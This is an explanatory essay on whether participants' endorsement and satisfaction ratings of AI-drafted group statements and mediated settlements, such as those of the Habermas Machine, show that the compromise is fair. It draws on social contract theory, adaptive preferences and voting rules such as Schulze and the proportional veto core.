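# Do fairness ratings show that an AI-drafted compromise is fair?

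## What is rated when people score an AI-drafted compromise

An AI-drafted compromise is a text that an AI system writes from several people's stated views, intended to be acceptable to all of them. Some are group statements on public questions, such as whether a country should lower its speed limits. Others are proposed settlements for private disputes, such as one between an online seller and an unhappy buyer. An AI mediator is a system that collects the parties' views and proposes such a text, or otherwise helps them settle. Researchers mostly judge the results by asking the people involved to rate how far they agree with the text, how satisfied they are, and sometimes how fair they found the process. Most of these questions do not mention fairness, and it is not obvious that the scores measure it.

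### One group and one draft

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, ran an early version of the procedure. Five people in the United Kingdom read a political question, and each has five minutes to type an opinion of up to 200 words. A language model writes 16 draft statements from the opinions. A second model uses each person's opinion to predict how much that person would agree with each draft, and the system selects the draft with the highest average prediction. Each participant then sees the question, their own opinion and the selected draft, and scores the draft from 1 to 7, once for agreement and once for quality.

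Groups started out split on about half of the questions. On 41% of those, a statement from the system brought every member to at least "somewhat agree".

One of the drafts in the paper addresses whether to lower speed limits. Of the three people whose opinions went into it, two thought the limits were mostly fine, and the third wanted them lower because of pollution, fuel use and road deaths. The draft calls the present limits appropriate, asks for stricter enforcement near schools, and suggests educating people about fuel efficiency and pollution. It acknowledges the third person's reasons but reaches the opposite conclusion. That person might still give it a 5, and the rating wouldn't show whether they did so because the mention of pollution pleased them, because enforcement is better than nothing, or because the draft reads well.

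### The scores in use

Agreement on a 7-point scale is only one of the measures in use. The Subjective Value Inventory has the clearest wording for several of the others. *What do people value when they negotiate?* (Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu, 2006) presents this inventory, a 16-question form developed for negotiations between humans.

- Endorsement score: a participant's answer, on a numbered scale, to how far they agree with the text. Bakker and colleagues' agreement question is of this kind.
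- Preference between two texts: participants choose or rank, as they did for the Habermas Machine, a later system that Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* Researchers can also work out a preference by comparing two endorsement scores.
- Quality: Bakker and colleagues asked for a rating of the writing "regardless of how much you may agree with it". *Agora* (2026) replaces the participant with a language model and a rubric, which awards points for being specific, giving reasons and acknowledging other perspectives.
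- Satisfaction with the process: "Do you feel your counterpart(s) listened to your concerns?" is the Inventory's version. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) used ratings of satisfaction, feeling heard and group effectiveness. Average satisfaction was 4.5 with no AI facilitator and 4.5 with either of two styles of AI facilitation.
- Satisfaction with the result: "How satisfied are you with your own outcome" opens the Inventory. Some scales mix this with the process. In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025), where language models play the disputants, a single five-step scale covers both whether the proposal met a party's concerns and whether the party felt respected.
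- Perceived fairness: how fair a person says a process or result is. The Inventory has "Would you characterize the negotiation process as fair?"
- Settlement rate: the share of disputes that end in a deal. Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, count its opposite, the share in which somebody walks away. Nobody has to answer a question at all.

Only one of these seven was designed to be about fairness. Even in the Inventory, the word appears in only two of the sixteen questions. Such questions are not hard to write. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) simply asked people whether hiring or bail decisions in their country are fair, with separate questions on equal chances and respectful treatment.

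### Kinds of fairness

Perceived fairness is how fair a person says a process or result is. Actual fairness is how well the process or result meets a standard stated independently of the ratings, and it means little until someone names the standard. The two can differ for each kind of fairness that matters here.

Procedural fairness is the fairness of the way people reached a decision. For the five-person group, a modest standard would be that everyone's opinion goes into the draft. Tessler and colleagues suggest a more technical standard, that the model predicting people's preferences should be equally accurate for everybody, including those who write in non-standard English. Participants can't see whether either standard is met. Bakker and colleagues left one or two opinions out of some drafts without telling participants, and the people whose opinions were left out still rated those drafts.

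Distributive fairness is about who gets what. A statement on speed limits allocates very little, so a dispute is a better example. Hale and Gratch had people play a seller in a dispute over a basketball jersey with a buyer played by a language model. The two sides negotiate over a refund, the hostile review each has posted, and possible apologies. Each side divides 100 points among these issues according to how much they matter to it, and its score is the total for what it obtains. Suppose they agree on a full refund, the withdrawal of both reviews, and no apologies. The buyer put 57 points on the refund and 16 on the removal of the seller's review, so it scores 73. A seller with the average weights scores about 30, all from the removal of the buyer's review.

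The deal is not fair by a standard of equal points. It may well be fair under a rule that customers who receive the wrong item get their money back, if the buyer is right about the jersey. The deal counts as a success in the settlement rate either way, and a seller who mainly wanted the argument to end might also call it fair.

Representational fairness is how faithfully a text reflects each person's view, including minority views. Some studies come close to measuring this directly. In *Generative Social Choice* (2023), participants rated how well a statement captured their opinion. In a sequel, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), a language model does the rating from a person's survey answers, on a scale where 6 means that the statement captures the complete details of that person's opinion and reasoning. But fairness depends on everyone's ratings together. If a statement scores 6 for four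 members of a group and 1 for the fifth, the average is high even though the fifth is badly represented. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) raises the related concern that the evidence of minority opinions influencing the Habermas Machine's statements holds only on average across the experiments. Stricter standards, some from voting theory, must hold for every group.

### Reliability and validity

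A score is reliable if measuring the same thing again gives much the same result. To check this, Bakker and colleagues had every participant rate every draft twice, in a new order the second time, and computed Cohen's kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect consistency and 0 for the consistency expected by chance. They used a weighted form, which penalises a change from 2 to 7 more than a change from 5 to 6. In the evaluation data, 69% of participants passed the cut-off of 0.6.

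This filter removes people who were clicking at random, but it cannot show what the remaining ratings measure. Someone can rate a draft 6 both times even if it misrepresents their neighbour. Validity is the degree to which a score measures what people take it to measure, and four of the ways psychologists check it are useful here. Bakker and colleagues presented their score as a measure of agreement, so the criticisms that follow apply only to reading it as a measure of fairness.

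The first thing to check is whether the questions cover fairness. *Content Validation Guidelines* (2024) describes this as gauging whether the items on a scale adequately sample the content of the concept. The agreement question does badly because it contains nothing about fairness. Rewording it would not be enough, because the rating screen showed participants the draft and their own opinion but not the other four opinions, so they could not judge whether the draft was fair to anyone else. Even purpose-built justice scales have a gap. Colquitt (2015) points out that they tend to measure how far a decision-maker followed the rules of justice, but not how far the decision-maker broke them.

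The check for convergence looks at whether a score agrees with other measures of the same thing. *Subjective Value in Negotiation*, a manuscript of the Inventory study, reports such a check on 104 business students, who negotiated a fictional equipment sale in pairs and then filled in the Inventory along with existing scales of perceived justice. Feelings about the process correlated at 0.67 with perceived procedural justice, and feelings about the outcome at 0.62 with perceived distributive justice. Feelings about the outcome correlated at only 0.25 with the points the students had won, and feelings about the process did not correlate significantly with those points. I would not call this a failure of the fairness scales, because points show how favourable a deal was to the person rating it, not how fair it was.

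The five-person group was not asked about fairness, so its agreement scores cannot be compared with fairness ratings. The secret omissions are arguably a better test, because the experimenters knew about this unfairness and the participants did not. On a 7-point scale, people whose opinions the model never received scored their agreement 0.47 of a point lower on average than those whose opinions it used (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.73). Their quality ratings barely differed. Agreement scores are therefore somewhat informative about whether a person's view was included. However, the difference is small, and a person whose view another member shared may have lost nothing by the omission.

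A fairness score also needs discrimination, which means it should stay the same when only something irrelevant changes, such as flattery or luck. The Inventory passes one such test, since agreeable students did not give noticeably higher scores than disagreeable ones. It separates its own parts less well, since students who were happy with their outcome also tended to rate the procedure as just (a correlation of 0.56).

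Bakker and colleagues did not test whether flattery raises agreement. One could test this by adding a line praising the group's thoughtful opinions to half of the drafts and leaving the text otherwise unchanged. Any resulting rise in agreement would have nothing to do with fairness. Luck also affects ratings, because a member who happens to be grouped with four allies will probably like the draft. Good prose may matter as well. The training that raised agreement also raised the quality ratings, and Bakker and colleagues say they do not know exactly why people preferred the statements. Tessler and colleagues add that in much larger groups, optimising for endorsement might produce short, bland statements, which are easy to agree with.

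The remaining question is whether a score predicts later results. When the business students later rated former counterparts as possible teammates for a graded exercise, those with higher Inventory scores gave their counterpart higher ratings, while points won made no difference. *The objective value of subjective value* (Curhan, Elfenbein and Eisenkraft, 2010) reports that negotiators who felt better after a first round also did better in a second, even after controlling for the first round's economic results. Both findings show that such feelings matter, but they concern goodwill and performance, and an unfair deal could produce either. The speed-limit group has no later results to predict, because its session was over within an hour. A proper test might be to go back to the group after a month, show each member the other four opinions, and ask whether they still stand by the statement.

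### An older argument about quality

Lawyers and mediators were debating this long before language models could draft compromises. In July 1987, practitioners and academics met for two days in Madison, Wisconsin, to discuss how to identify and measure quality in dispute resolution. In *Defining Quality in Dispute Resolution*, Bush (1989) drew fifty different statements of what quality is from the meeting's notes and tapes and grouped them under six standards.

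| Standard | Number of statements | Example: quality means that... |
|---|---|---|
| Individual satisfaction | 13 | both parties feel fully heard |
| Individual autonomy | 3 | the parties learn to resolve disputes |
| Social control | 3 | social conflict decreases |
| Social justice | 22 | neither side has a procedural advantage |
| Social solidarity | 5 | the community grows stronger |
| Personal transformation | 4 | the parties come to appreciate each other's situation |

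The counts are weak evidence of importance, because many of the statements were only implicit in what speakers said and more than half would also fit under a second standard. The sorting is more interesting, because Bush puts the parties' feeling that the outcome did not unduly favour the other side under individual satisfaction, but the actual absence of a procedural advantage under social justice. Social justice also includes the absence of harm to third parties, who do not fill in a questionnaire.

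Speakers at the workshop also disagreed about whether one definition could serve for every dispute. Some, for example, would approve of a labour mediator who lets workers go back into the plant without raising doubts about the settlement's fairness, because finality matters so much in labour disputes, but would still want a family mediator to stop a couple from signing a lopsided agreement. Most participants seemed to Bush content to accept several definitions, but Bush had come to think that the definitions conflict and that people have to rank them.

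There is a serious case for ranking party satisfaction highly. When Curhan and colleagues asked people what had mattered to them in recent negotiations, half listed nothing about the objective terms of the deal, and those who did list terms rated them no more important than things like respect or being listened to. An outsider scoring the terms would miss much of that. But *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) finds that critics of AI mediation repeatedly argue that endorsement alone is not enough and that participants must also be able to trace and contest how a text represents them.

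When the people involved rate an AI-drafted compromise highly, how much can anyone infer about its fairness, and by which standard? When should their own judgement be the standard?

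## Theory: how a well-liked compromise can be unfair

### Agreement as the standard

People who trust ratings can argue that fairness between people is simply what they can all accept. If five informed people freely accept a text, it would then be fair to them, and their agreement would be the standard of fairness rather than a proxy for it.

This is a form of social contract theory, the tradition of Thomas Hobbes, John Locke and, in the twentieth century, John Rawls. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract* (1996) explains that the theory's distinctive claim is that agreement itself justifies what is agreed. Each person may agree for their own reasons, and those reasons don't have to rest on a further truth about fairness. The view suits group statements well because people disagree about what is fair, and an outsider who overrules them has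 to rely on one of the disputed standards. The parties also know more about their own lives than an outsider does. Mediation has a similar basis. Under South Carolina Courts' *Standards of Conduct for Mediators*, it relies on the parties' ability to reach a voluntary, uncoerced agreement.

Philosophers disagree about whether agreement makes a rule just, in the way that crossing the line first makes someone the winner of a race, or is only evidence that the rule is just. Rawls was sometimes drawn to the stronger claim but settled on a version of the weaker one. This matters for ratings because, if agreement is only evidence, whether that evidence is valid is still an open question.

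Ratings also differ from the kind of agreement most of these philosophers have in mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no prominent theorist thinks that a survey of people's present attitudes settles whether an arrangement is justified. Theorists usually ask what people would accept if they were better informed or more impartial. An AI system that predicts how much each person would agree with a draft also estimates hypothetical agreement, but it predicts the reactions of people as they are now, mistakes included.

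Ronald Dworkin objected that what an improved version of you would accept cannot bind you. The usual reply is that the imagined agreement does not bind anyone and only brings out reasons the actual person already has. That reply works only if the improved version is fairly similar to the actual person. Perfectly rational parties, for example, might have no religious beliefs, which would make them poor guides to how religious citizens should live together.

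For actual ratings to settle what is fair, then, the raters need at least good information, real alternatives and roughly equal power.

Being informed includes knowing what the text commits people to and what the others wanted. The participants in the speed-limit exercise could not see the other opinions, so their agreement did not meet this condition. Informed agreement is hard to guarantee even in ordinary mediation. The South Carolina standards state that a mediator cannot personally ensure that each party made a fully informed choice. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, add that the setting in which people answer shapes their preferences, and that few existing tools do much to prompt participants to reflect. They would use AI-written collective statements to help a group think, but not to settle binding decisions.

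People accept or reject a proposal by comparing it with an alternative. Hobbes could plausibly say that everyone would accept government because he was comparing it with anarchy. If the choice is between a government that funds the arts and one that doesn't, people no longer all agree. A participant who sees only one draft can compare it only with having no statement.

Unequal power is easiest to see in a dispute over money. Suppose a landlord and a departing tenant disagree about a £1,000 deposit. If they fail to settle, the landlord gets £600, the tenant gets nothing, and legal costs take the rest. John Nash's well-known bargaining solution maximises the product of the two parties' gains over what they would get without a deal. If the landlord receives x pounds, this means maximising (x − 600)(1,000 − x), which gives £800 to the landlord and £200 to the tenant. Both are £200 better off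 than without a deal, and both may rate the settlement highly. But if the lease entitles the tenant to the whole deposit, the settlement is badly unfair by that standard. Rawls rejected bargaining solutions for this reason, writing that "to each according to his threat advantage is hardly a principle of fairness".

A defender of consent can fairly reply that power is never perfectly equal, so requiring equal power is useless because no real agreement could meet that condition. A more modest test could be whether the tenant would still accept £200 if going to court were free.

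### Preferences that adapt

Suppose court is free and the tenant knows the law, but happily takes the £200 anyway because every previous landlord kept the whole deposit. All three conditions seem to hold, but something still looks wrong.

The philosopher Jon Elster gave the classic account of this problem in *Sour grapes* (2016), a chapter first published in 1983. The title comes from the fable of a fox that cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster asks why satisfying people's wants should be the criterion of justice if people adjust their wants to what they think they can get. The fox says it loses nothing by going without the grapes, but it says so only because it cannot have them. The foreword to Elster's book adds that if preferences adapted without limit, people would be satisfied whatever anyone did, so the aim of satisfying them would give no guidance. If that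 happened in a rating study, participants would give every draft a 7.

The economist Amartya Sen raised a related worry about people who adapt to deprivation. In LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns quotes his description of someone who is ill-fed, unsheltered and ill but ranks high in happiness after learning to "take pleasure in small mercies". According to Breakey, Elster objects that adapted preferences are not autonomous, while Sen and Martha Nussbaum object that they lead people away from objectively good things and hold back social change. So Elster would look at how the tenant came to be content, while Sen would look at the missing £800.

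*In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many adapted preferences are fully rational, and that we can tell which ones are by how the person appraises them. A runner who takes up painting after an injury may be glad of the change even knowing what caused it. The tenant could be asked a similar question: "You expect little because of how earlier landlords treated you. Knowing that, are you still content with £200?" This leaves the judgement with the person affected, as the consent view requires, but it takes much more reflection than rating agreement on a 7-point scale.

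Outsiders can also see adaptation where there is none. Robeyns reports several such mistakes described by the philosopher Serene Khader. An observer may mistake a lack of options for a psychological effect, or may miss a trade-off. For example, the tenant may be giving up £800 to secure a good reference. Evidence is mixed on how common adaptation is. In a British study of people born in 1970, Tania Burchardt found that past deprivation strongly influenced whether sixteen-year-olds stayed in education, even among those who had the opportunity. David Clark concluded that the evidence from development studies gives the adaptation argument only limited support.

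Burchardt's approach suggests looking for adaptation by comparing different tenants' ratings of the same £200 settlement, since a single rating of 7 can't show it. If tenants with a history of bad treatment consistently rated the settlement higher than other tenants did, that would be a reason to distrust their scores as a measure of distributive fairness.

### Five people and two texts

The consent view also requires everyone to agree, but most studies combine scores from people who agree to different degrees. Suppose five people score two texts from 1 to 7.

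| | Scores | Mean | Lowest score | Product of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 7, 7, 7, 7, 1 | 5.8 | 1 | 2,401 |
| Text B | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5.0 | 5 | 3,125 |

Text A has the higher mean, and four of the five people prefer it. Text B has the higher lowest score and the higher product. Each comparison depends on an assumption about what the numbers mean, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets out most of these assumptions.

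Comparing means assumes that a point is worth the same to everyone. In moving from B to A, four people gain two points each and the fifth loses four, for a net gain of four points. If each of the fifth person's points were worth more than two of anyone else's, B would have the higher total.

Comparing lowest scores does not require equal steps between scores, but it does require that levels be comparable across people, so that the fifth person's 1 is known to be worse than another person's 5. If the fifth person marks harshly and gives a 1 where the others would give a 6, then A leaves nobody as badly off as B does. Judging by the lowest score resembles Rawls's principle of judging arrangements by how the worst-off fare, although Rawls applied it to things like income and opportunities, not to satisfaction.

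Comparing products doesn't require people's units to match, because doubling all of one person's scores doubles both products and leaves the ranking unchanged. But each person's zero has to mean something, such as being no better off than without a deal. On a 7-point agreement scale, the position of zero is arbitrary. Relabelling the same answers from 2 to 8 makes A's product 8,192 and B's 7,776, so the product now favours A.

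Counting who prefers which text avoids all of these comparisons because it uses only each person's own ranking. But it treats the fifth person's drop from 5 to 1 the same as a drop from 5 to 4. The median score, which some theorists recommend, doesn't reflect the size of that drop either, since A's median is 7 and would stay 7 whatever the fifth person answered.

Another argument for rankings is practical. Tessler and colleagues recount that Bakker and colleagues tried several rules for combining predicted scores, from weighing everyone equally to considering only the most dissenting participant, and warn that such rules may reward people who exaggerate. If only the lowest score counts, for instance, a person who gives 1 to everything except their favourite text will often get that text. Rankings limit the room for exaggeration but do not remove it. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved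 in the 1970s that, with three or more options, every ranking-based rule that always selects a single winner will sometimes reward a false ranking, unless one person dictates the result.

This arithmetic doesn't establish that B is fairer. Suppose the texts are about a public park, and A closes the only step-free entrance, which the fifth person uses. Then A is unfair by the standard of equal access, and the score of 1 is a useful warning. But suppose A keeps the park open to teenagers, and the fifth person simply dislikes teenagers. The scores could be the same. Contractualism, a branch of social contract theory, addresses this difference by asking for principles that people could not *reasonably* reject, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it. A score of 1 shows that somebody rejected the text, but we can't judge whether the rejection was reasonable without knowing the reason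 for it.

### Why the Schulze rule favours majorities

The Habermas Machine chooses among its drafts with the Schulze rule, which works from rankings. *Split Cycle* (2020) defines the rule formally. One draft wins against another if more people prefer it, and the margin is the number who prefer the winner minus the number who prefer the loser. A path from X to Z is a chain of wins, such as X over Y and then Y over Z, and its strength is the smallest margin in the chain. X defeats Z if the strongest path from X to Z is stronger than the strongest path from Z to X. The rule selects a draft that no other draft defeats.

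The paths resolve cycles. Suppose nine people rank three texts, and X beats Y by 7 to 2, Y beats Z by 6 to 3, and Z beats X by 5 to 4. Every text loses to another, so pairwise majorities alone give no winner. The margins are 5, 3 and 1. X has a path to Z through Y with strength 3, while Z's path to X has strength 1, so X defeats Z. X also defeats Y, because its path to Y has strength 5 and Y's path to X has strength 1, so X wins.

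If there is no cycle at the top, the rule follows the majority. *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* (2026) includes a proof that a text which more than half the voters rank first is always the sole Schulze winner. No other text beats it head to head, so no path leads back to it. In the park example, four of the five people rank A first, so A wins however strongly the fifth person objects.

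*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, by Jay Chooi and colleagues, argues that this makes Schulze a doubtful choice for finding common ground. The designers of the Habermas Machine chose it because adding exact copies of a text does not change the result, which seems useful when a language model can easily produce many near-identical drafts. But Chooi and colleagues describe a model that writes 99 neutral summaries and one that insults a minority. If voters regard the neutral summaries as interchangeable and a slight majority prefers the insulting one, the insulting one wins. The property also covers only exact copies, which every voter treats alike, so small differences between drafts can still affect the outcome.

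Majority rule is a standard of procedural fairness because it gives every ranking equal weight. If a group agreed in advance to decide by majority, its procedure would be fair by that standard even if it chose A. However, presenting A as a statement of what all five people accept would be misleading.

### A veto for minorities

As an alternative, Chooi and colleagues propose the proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. It gives every group of voters a power to block texts in proportion to its size. Take n people and a pool of m candidate texts. A coalition of t people blocks a text if there are s other texts that every member of the coalition prefers to it, and

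s/m > 1 − t/n.

The core consists of all the texts that no coalition blocks. For five people and ten candidates, the requirement looks like this.

| People in the coalition | Texts they must all prefer to the one they block |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 7 |
| 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 |

Two of the five people can therefore block a text if both rank the same seven or more of the ten candidates above it. If one dislikes the text for being too strict and the other for being too lenient, they will probably prefer different alternatives and so be unable to block it.

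The core does not always protect a lone dissenter. Suppose A and B are the only candidates, and four of five people prefer A while the fifth prefers B. To block A without the others, the fifth person would need to prefer more than 80% of the pool to A, but B is only half the pool. The other four can block B because they need to prefer only more than 20% of the pool to B, and A is half. The core therefore contains only A. But if the pool has eight more drafts and the fifth person ranks A below all nine others, they can block A by themselves.

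Finding a text in the core can be quite easy. In Chooi and colleagues' method, a language model produces a large pool of drafts, and randomly chosen people, one after another, each strike out their least favourite until one draft remains. With high probability, that draft is in the core or close to it. The number of drafts and answers needed depends on how close to the core the draft has to be, not on the size of the population.

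To compare this approach with others, Chooi and colleagues simulated public debates on six topics. For each run, a language model played 100 people with different backgrounds, wrote one statement for each of them, and ranked all 100 statements from each person's point of view. The voting rules used only 20 people and 20 statements. The researchers then calculated how much the blocking threshold would have to rise before nobody in the full population could block the chosen statement. A statement in the core scores 0, and lower scores are better.

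| Rule | Abortion | Trust in institutions |
|---|---|---|
| A rule designed to find the core | 0.0008 | 0.0014 |
| Borda count (points for each place in a ranking) | 0.0075 | 0.0025 |
| Schulze | 0.0108 | 0.0033 |
| Instant runoff (repeatedly drop the text with fewest first places) | 0.0203 | 0.0050 |
| Plurality (most first places wins) | 0.0865 | 0.0128 |
| A random statement | 0.0609 | 0.0072 |

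The rules ranked in the same order on all six topics and in collections of real-world preference data. Schulze did clearly worse than the rule built for the purpose, as expected, but it still came close to the core. Even on abortion, raising the threshold by about one percentage point would have been enough, on average, to put its choice in the core. Though they are only averages, these results are a better argument against plurality, which did worse than picking at random, than against Schulze.

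The larger failures came from language models that wrote a common-ground statement themselves. When the simulated population was mixed, a model given only the topic scored 0.0103 on abortion, about the same as Schulze. When all the voters were conservatives, it scored 0.2775, worse than a random statement at 0.1751. Giving the model descriptions of 20 of the voters lowered its score to 0.1065, while the rule designed to find the core scored 0.0013. A compromise that a model writes from the topic alone may suit the public at large much better than it suits a particular group.

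A language model generated all the preferences in the main experiments, so the experiments cannot show whether real participants would find the chosen statements fair. The core also takes rankings as given, so a tenant who has learned to expect nothing will not use a veto against a £200 settlement.

The protection a veto gives also depends on which texts count as candidates. Suppose a drafting model favours the majority and produces nine slight variations on A plus a single B. The fifth person can block only the variation they like least, because every other variation has a worse one below it in their ranking. Their veto is formally the same as before, but it no longer protects them. Chooi and colleagues accept that the source of the drafts must be broadly acceptable to the voters. They suggest a politically moderate model, one trained for the task, or drafts written from the viewpoints of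 randomly chosen participants, as in their simulations. Tessler and colleagues say that the Habermas Machine had no mechanism to make its drafts diverse beyond avoiding exact duplicates.

Generative social choice, another line of work on AI-written statements, avoids some of this by producing several statements instead of one. *Generative Social Choice* condensed the free-text opinions of 100 people into five statements. Its standard, balanced justified representation, requires assigning people to statements in groups of roughly equal size, here 20 people each. The assignment fails if any 20 people would all rate another possible statement at or above some level while each rates their assigned statement below it. The 2025 sequel, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, allows for statements of different lengths and for mistakes by the language model. If the predicted ratings can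 be wrong by up to β, and the model's statements can fall short of the best available by δ, the guarantee weakens by 2β + δ. The guarantee is a strong form of representational fairness for a report on what a population thinks, but it does not help five people who need one text, because each statement can be fair to its own group without being acceptable to the others.

### Choosing the best-rated draft

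Systems that write many drafts and keep the one with the best predicted rating raise a further question: does choosing on ratings make the result fairer? A small model helps to answer it. The numbers are invented for illustration and are not estimates from any study. Suppose a person's rating of a draft is

rating = 0.3 × fairness + 0.6 × outcome favourability + noise.

Fairness is how well the draft meets a named standard, such as the lease in the deposit dispute. Outcome favourability is how good the result is for the person rating it. The two are independent across drafts, and each has a variance of 1. The noise has a variance of 0.55 and covers everything else that affects the rating, such as the rater's mood or the quality of the prose. The rating therefore has a variance of 0.09 + 0.36 + 0.55 = 1 and a correlation of 0.3 with fairness.

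If everything follows a normal distribution, the best-rated of 16 drafts will on average have a rating 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Its fairness will on average be 0.3 × 1.77, or about 0.53 standard deviations above the mean, and its favourability twice that, about 1.06. Choosing by rating therefore tends to select a fairer draft, even though the ratings mostly reflect something other than fairness. There is still a 29% chance that the chosen draft is less fair than the average draft, and if all the drafts are equally unfair, choosing among them cannot help.

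The benefit depends heavily on how fairness and favourability are related across the drafts.

| Correlation between fairness and favourability | Correlation between rating and fairness | Average change in fairness, best-rated of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 0.55 | +0.98 |
| 0 | 0.30 | +0.53 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.8 | −0.21 | −0.38 |

With these weights, choosing on ratings begins to do harm once the correlation between fairness and favourability falls below −0.5. The correlation could easily be that low for the landlord in the deposit dispute, since every extra pound for the landlord moves the settlement further from the lease. In all four rows the chosen draft would be rated well above average, by 1.5 to 1.9 points, so the harm would be hard to detect from the rating alone.

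Averaging several people's ratings often gives a better measure of fairness than one person's rating. Suppose five people rate each draft, with independent noise, and fairness is again unrelated to favourability. If a draft that suits one of them suits them all, the average rating correlates with fairness at 0.40. If their interests are unrelated, the correlation rises to 0.58. If one person's gain is always another's loss, favourability cancels out of the average and the correlation reaches 0.67. The case for asking everyone affected is therefore strongest where their interests conflict most.

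Averaging cancels out raters' biases only if everyone affected is among the raters. Suppose five residents of one street are choosing among plans that send lorries down the next street. Plans that divert more lorries suit all five better but are less fair to their neighbours, so averaging the five ratings does not remove the bias. The bias has a larger effect when there are more drafts to choose from. At a correlation of −0.8, a single resident's favourite among 1,000 drafts would on average be 0.69 standard deviations less fair than a typical draft, compared with 0.38 for the favourite among 16. If the neighbours rated the plans too, their low scores would offset the residents' high ones.

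## Experiments in which participants rated an AI mediator

The Habermas Machine is the best-known system that writes many drafts and keeps the one it predicts people will like best. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (*Science*, 2024).

### From five opinions to one statement

A session starts with a yes-or-no question, such as whether voting should be compulsory. Each member of the group, which usually has five people, rates their agreement and explains their view in three to ten sentences. One language model then drafts candidate group statements, perhaps 32. A second model, the reward model, estimates how much each person would agree with each candidate, a task Tessler and colleagues (2026) phrase as "would the person with opinion X like statement Y?"

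These estimates are used to predict how each person would rank the statements, and the Schulze rule picks a winner from the predicted rankings in a simulated election. Participants then rank statements themselves, and the same rule picks a winner from their real rankings. The group receives this winning statement, and each person writes a critique of it. The system drafts new statements from the opinions, the critiques and the winning statement, and the participants rank again. They then choose between the first statement they picked and the revised one. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

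*Habermas Machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, describes how the researchers trained the two models. The drafting model learned in three rounds from its own earlier statements, and the researchers kept only those that people had scored above 5 out of 7 for quality. The reward model learned from participants' rankings of four statements at a time. The researchers split each ranking into pairs and fitted a Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning comparisons into scores. If statement A has the score a and statement B the score b for a given person, the model puts the probability that this person prefers A at

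1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)).

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%.

One model learned to write statements that people call good, and the other learned to predict which statements each person would prefer. Neither was trained on judgements of fairness, nor was the 2022 system by Bakker and colleagues. That system had no critique round, and people preferred its statements to the best human-written opinions more than 65% of the time.

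When the researchers disabled parts of the Habermas Machine to see which ones mattered, they found that the simulated election contributed most to high endorsement. Much of the system's success with participants therefore comes from choosing drafts that it predicts they will endorse. That is sensible if endorsement is the aim, but it makes endorsement a weaker test of anything else. For example, if the reward model has learned that people like statements that open with their own concern, it will favour such statements and participants' scores will rise, even if the rest of the text is no fairer to anyone.

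### The comparison with human mediators

In the main comparison, 75 groups compared statements from the Habermas Machine with statements from a human mediator. Participants preferred the AI's statement by a modest margin, 56% to 44%. The odds ratios in the AI's favour were 1.36 and 1.54, depending on the measure. An odds ratio of 1.54 would raise a 50% chance to about 61%.

The human mediators were paid but untrained, and came from the same pool as the participants. They had no critique round, so the comparison does not show what they could have done with a second attempt. The AI's texts were longer, and the researchers controlled for length in the analysis, but that control does not cover fluency or tone, which may be harder for a tired amateur writing under time pressure than for a language model.

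*Habermas Machine* also reports that the AI and the human mediators increased agreement within the group by about the same amount. If people preferred the AI's statements but came to agree no more than they did with human mediators, part of the preference was probably for how the statements were written.

As in the 2022 study, the endorsement question measures only how far each participant personally agrees with the statement, not how it treats the others. The overall preference figure also doesn't show whether majority and minority members had different preferences. In an invented example, 29% of participants hold a minority view in their group. If minority members chose the AI's statement 40% of the time and majority members 62.5%, the total would still be 56%. A reader who cares about representational fairness would want the two figures separately.

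### Three meanings of "fair"

In the *Science* article, Tessler and colleagues asked people outside the groups directly about fairness, but the results are unclear. In the article's summary, they state that external judges gave the AI's statements higher ratings for "perceived fairness". In the results section, which covers 155 third-party raters, they report no significant difference between AI and human statements on whether the text was a "fair summary" or on whether it included the minority view.

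These two accounts conflict unless "perceived fairness" refers to some other question. The summary may be using "fairness" for a rating of bias, since the abstract describes the AI's statements as rated more "informative, clear, and unbiased", and the 2026 paper describes them as seeming more impartial. If so, the raters found the AI's texts less slanted but not fairer as summaries. Those judgements are compatible, because a text can be even in tone and still leave out somebody's argument. Until someone clears up the discrepancy, the results section is the better guide because it is more specific. Its finding does not prove that the two kinds of statement were equally fair, as a sample of 155 raters could miss a small difference.

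The researchers also use "fair" for the way the system counts votes. The Schulze rule is fair by design in the sense that it gives every ranking equal weight. But the rankings in the simulated election are predictions from a reward model. If the model gets a person's ranking wrong, that person's vote still counts equally but supports the wrong text. Tessler and colleagues propose showing people the predictions so that they can correct them during the session.

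The accuracy of the reward model's predictions depends heavily on its training data. This small model predicted rankings better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger general-purpose model, because the researchers had trained it on human preferences for exactly this task. Those preferences came from 2,110 people in the United Kingdom, and people over 65 were underrepresented. The system did equally well with a demographically representative sample, in what the researchers called a virtual citizens' assembly. They still want targeted tests for particular groups, since predictions that are good on average could still be poor for some of them.

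The remaining sense of "fair" concerns the text itself. The researchers tried to measure this representational fairness without asking anyone to judge it. They used text embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model assigns to passages so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Comparing the embeddings of "Voting should be compulsory" and "Voting should not be compulsory" gives a direction from one side of the question to the other. The researchers placed the opinions and the group statement along this direction, and group statements usually fell between the opinions that went into them.

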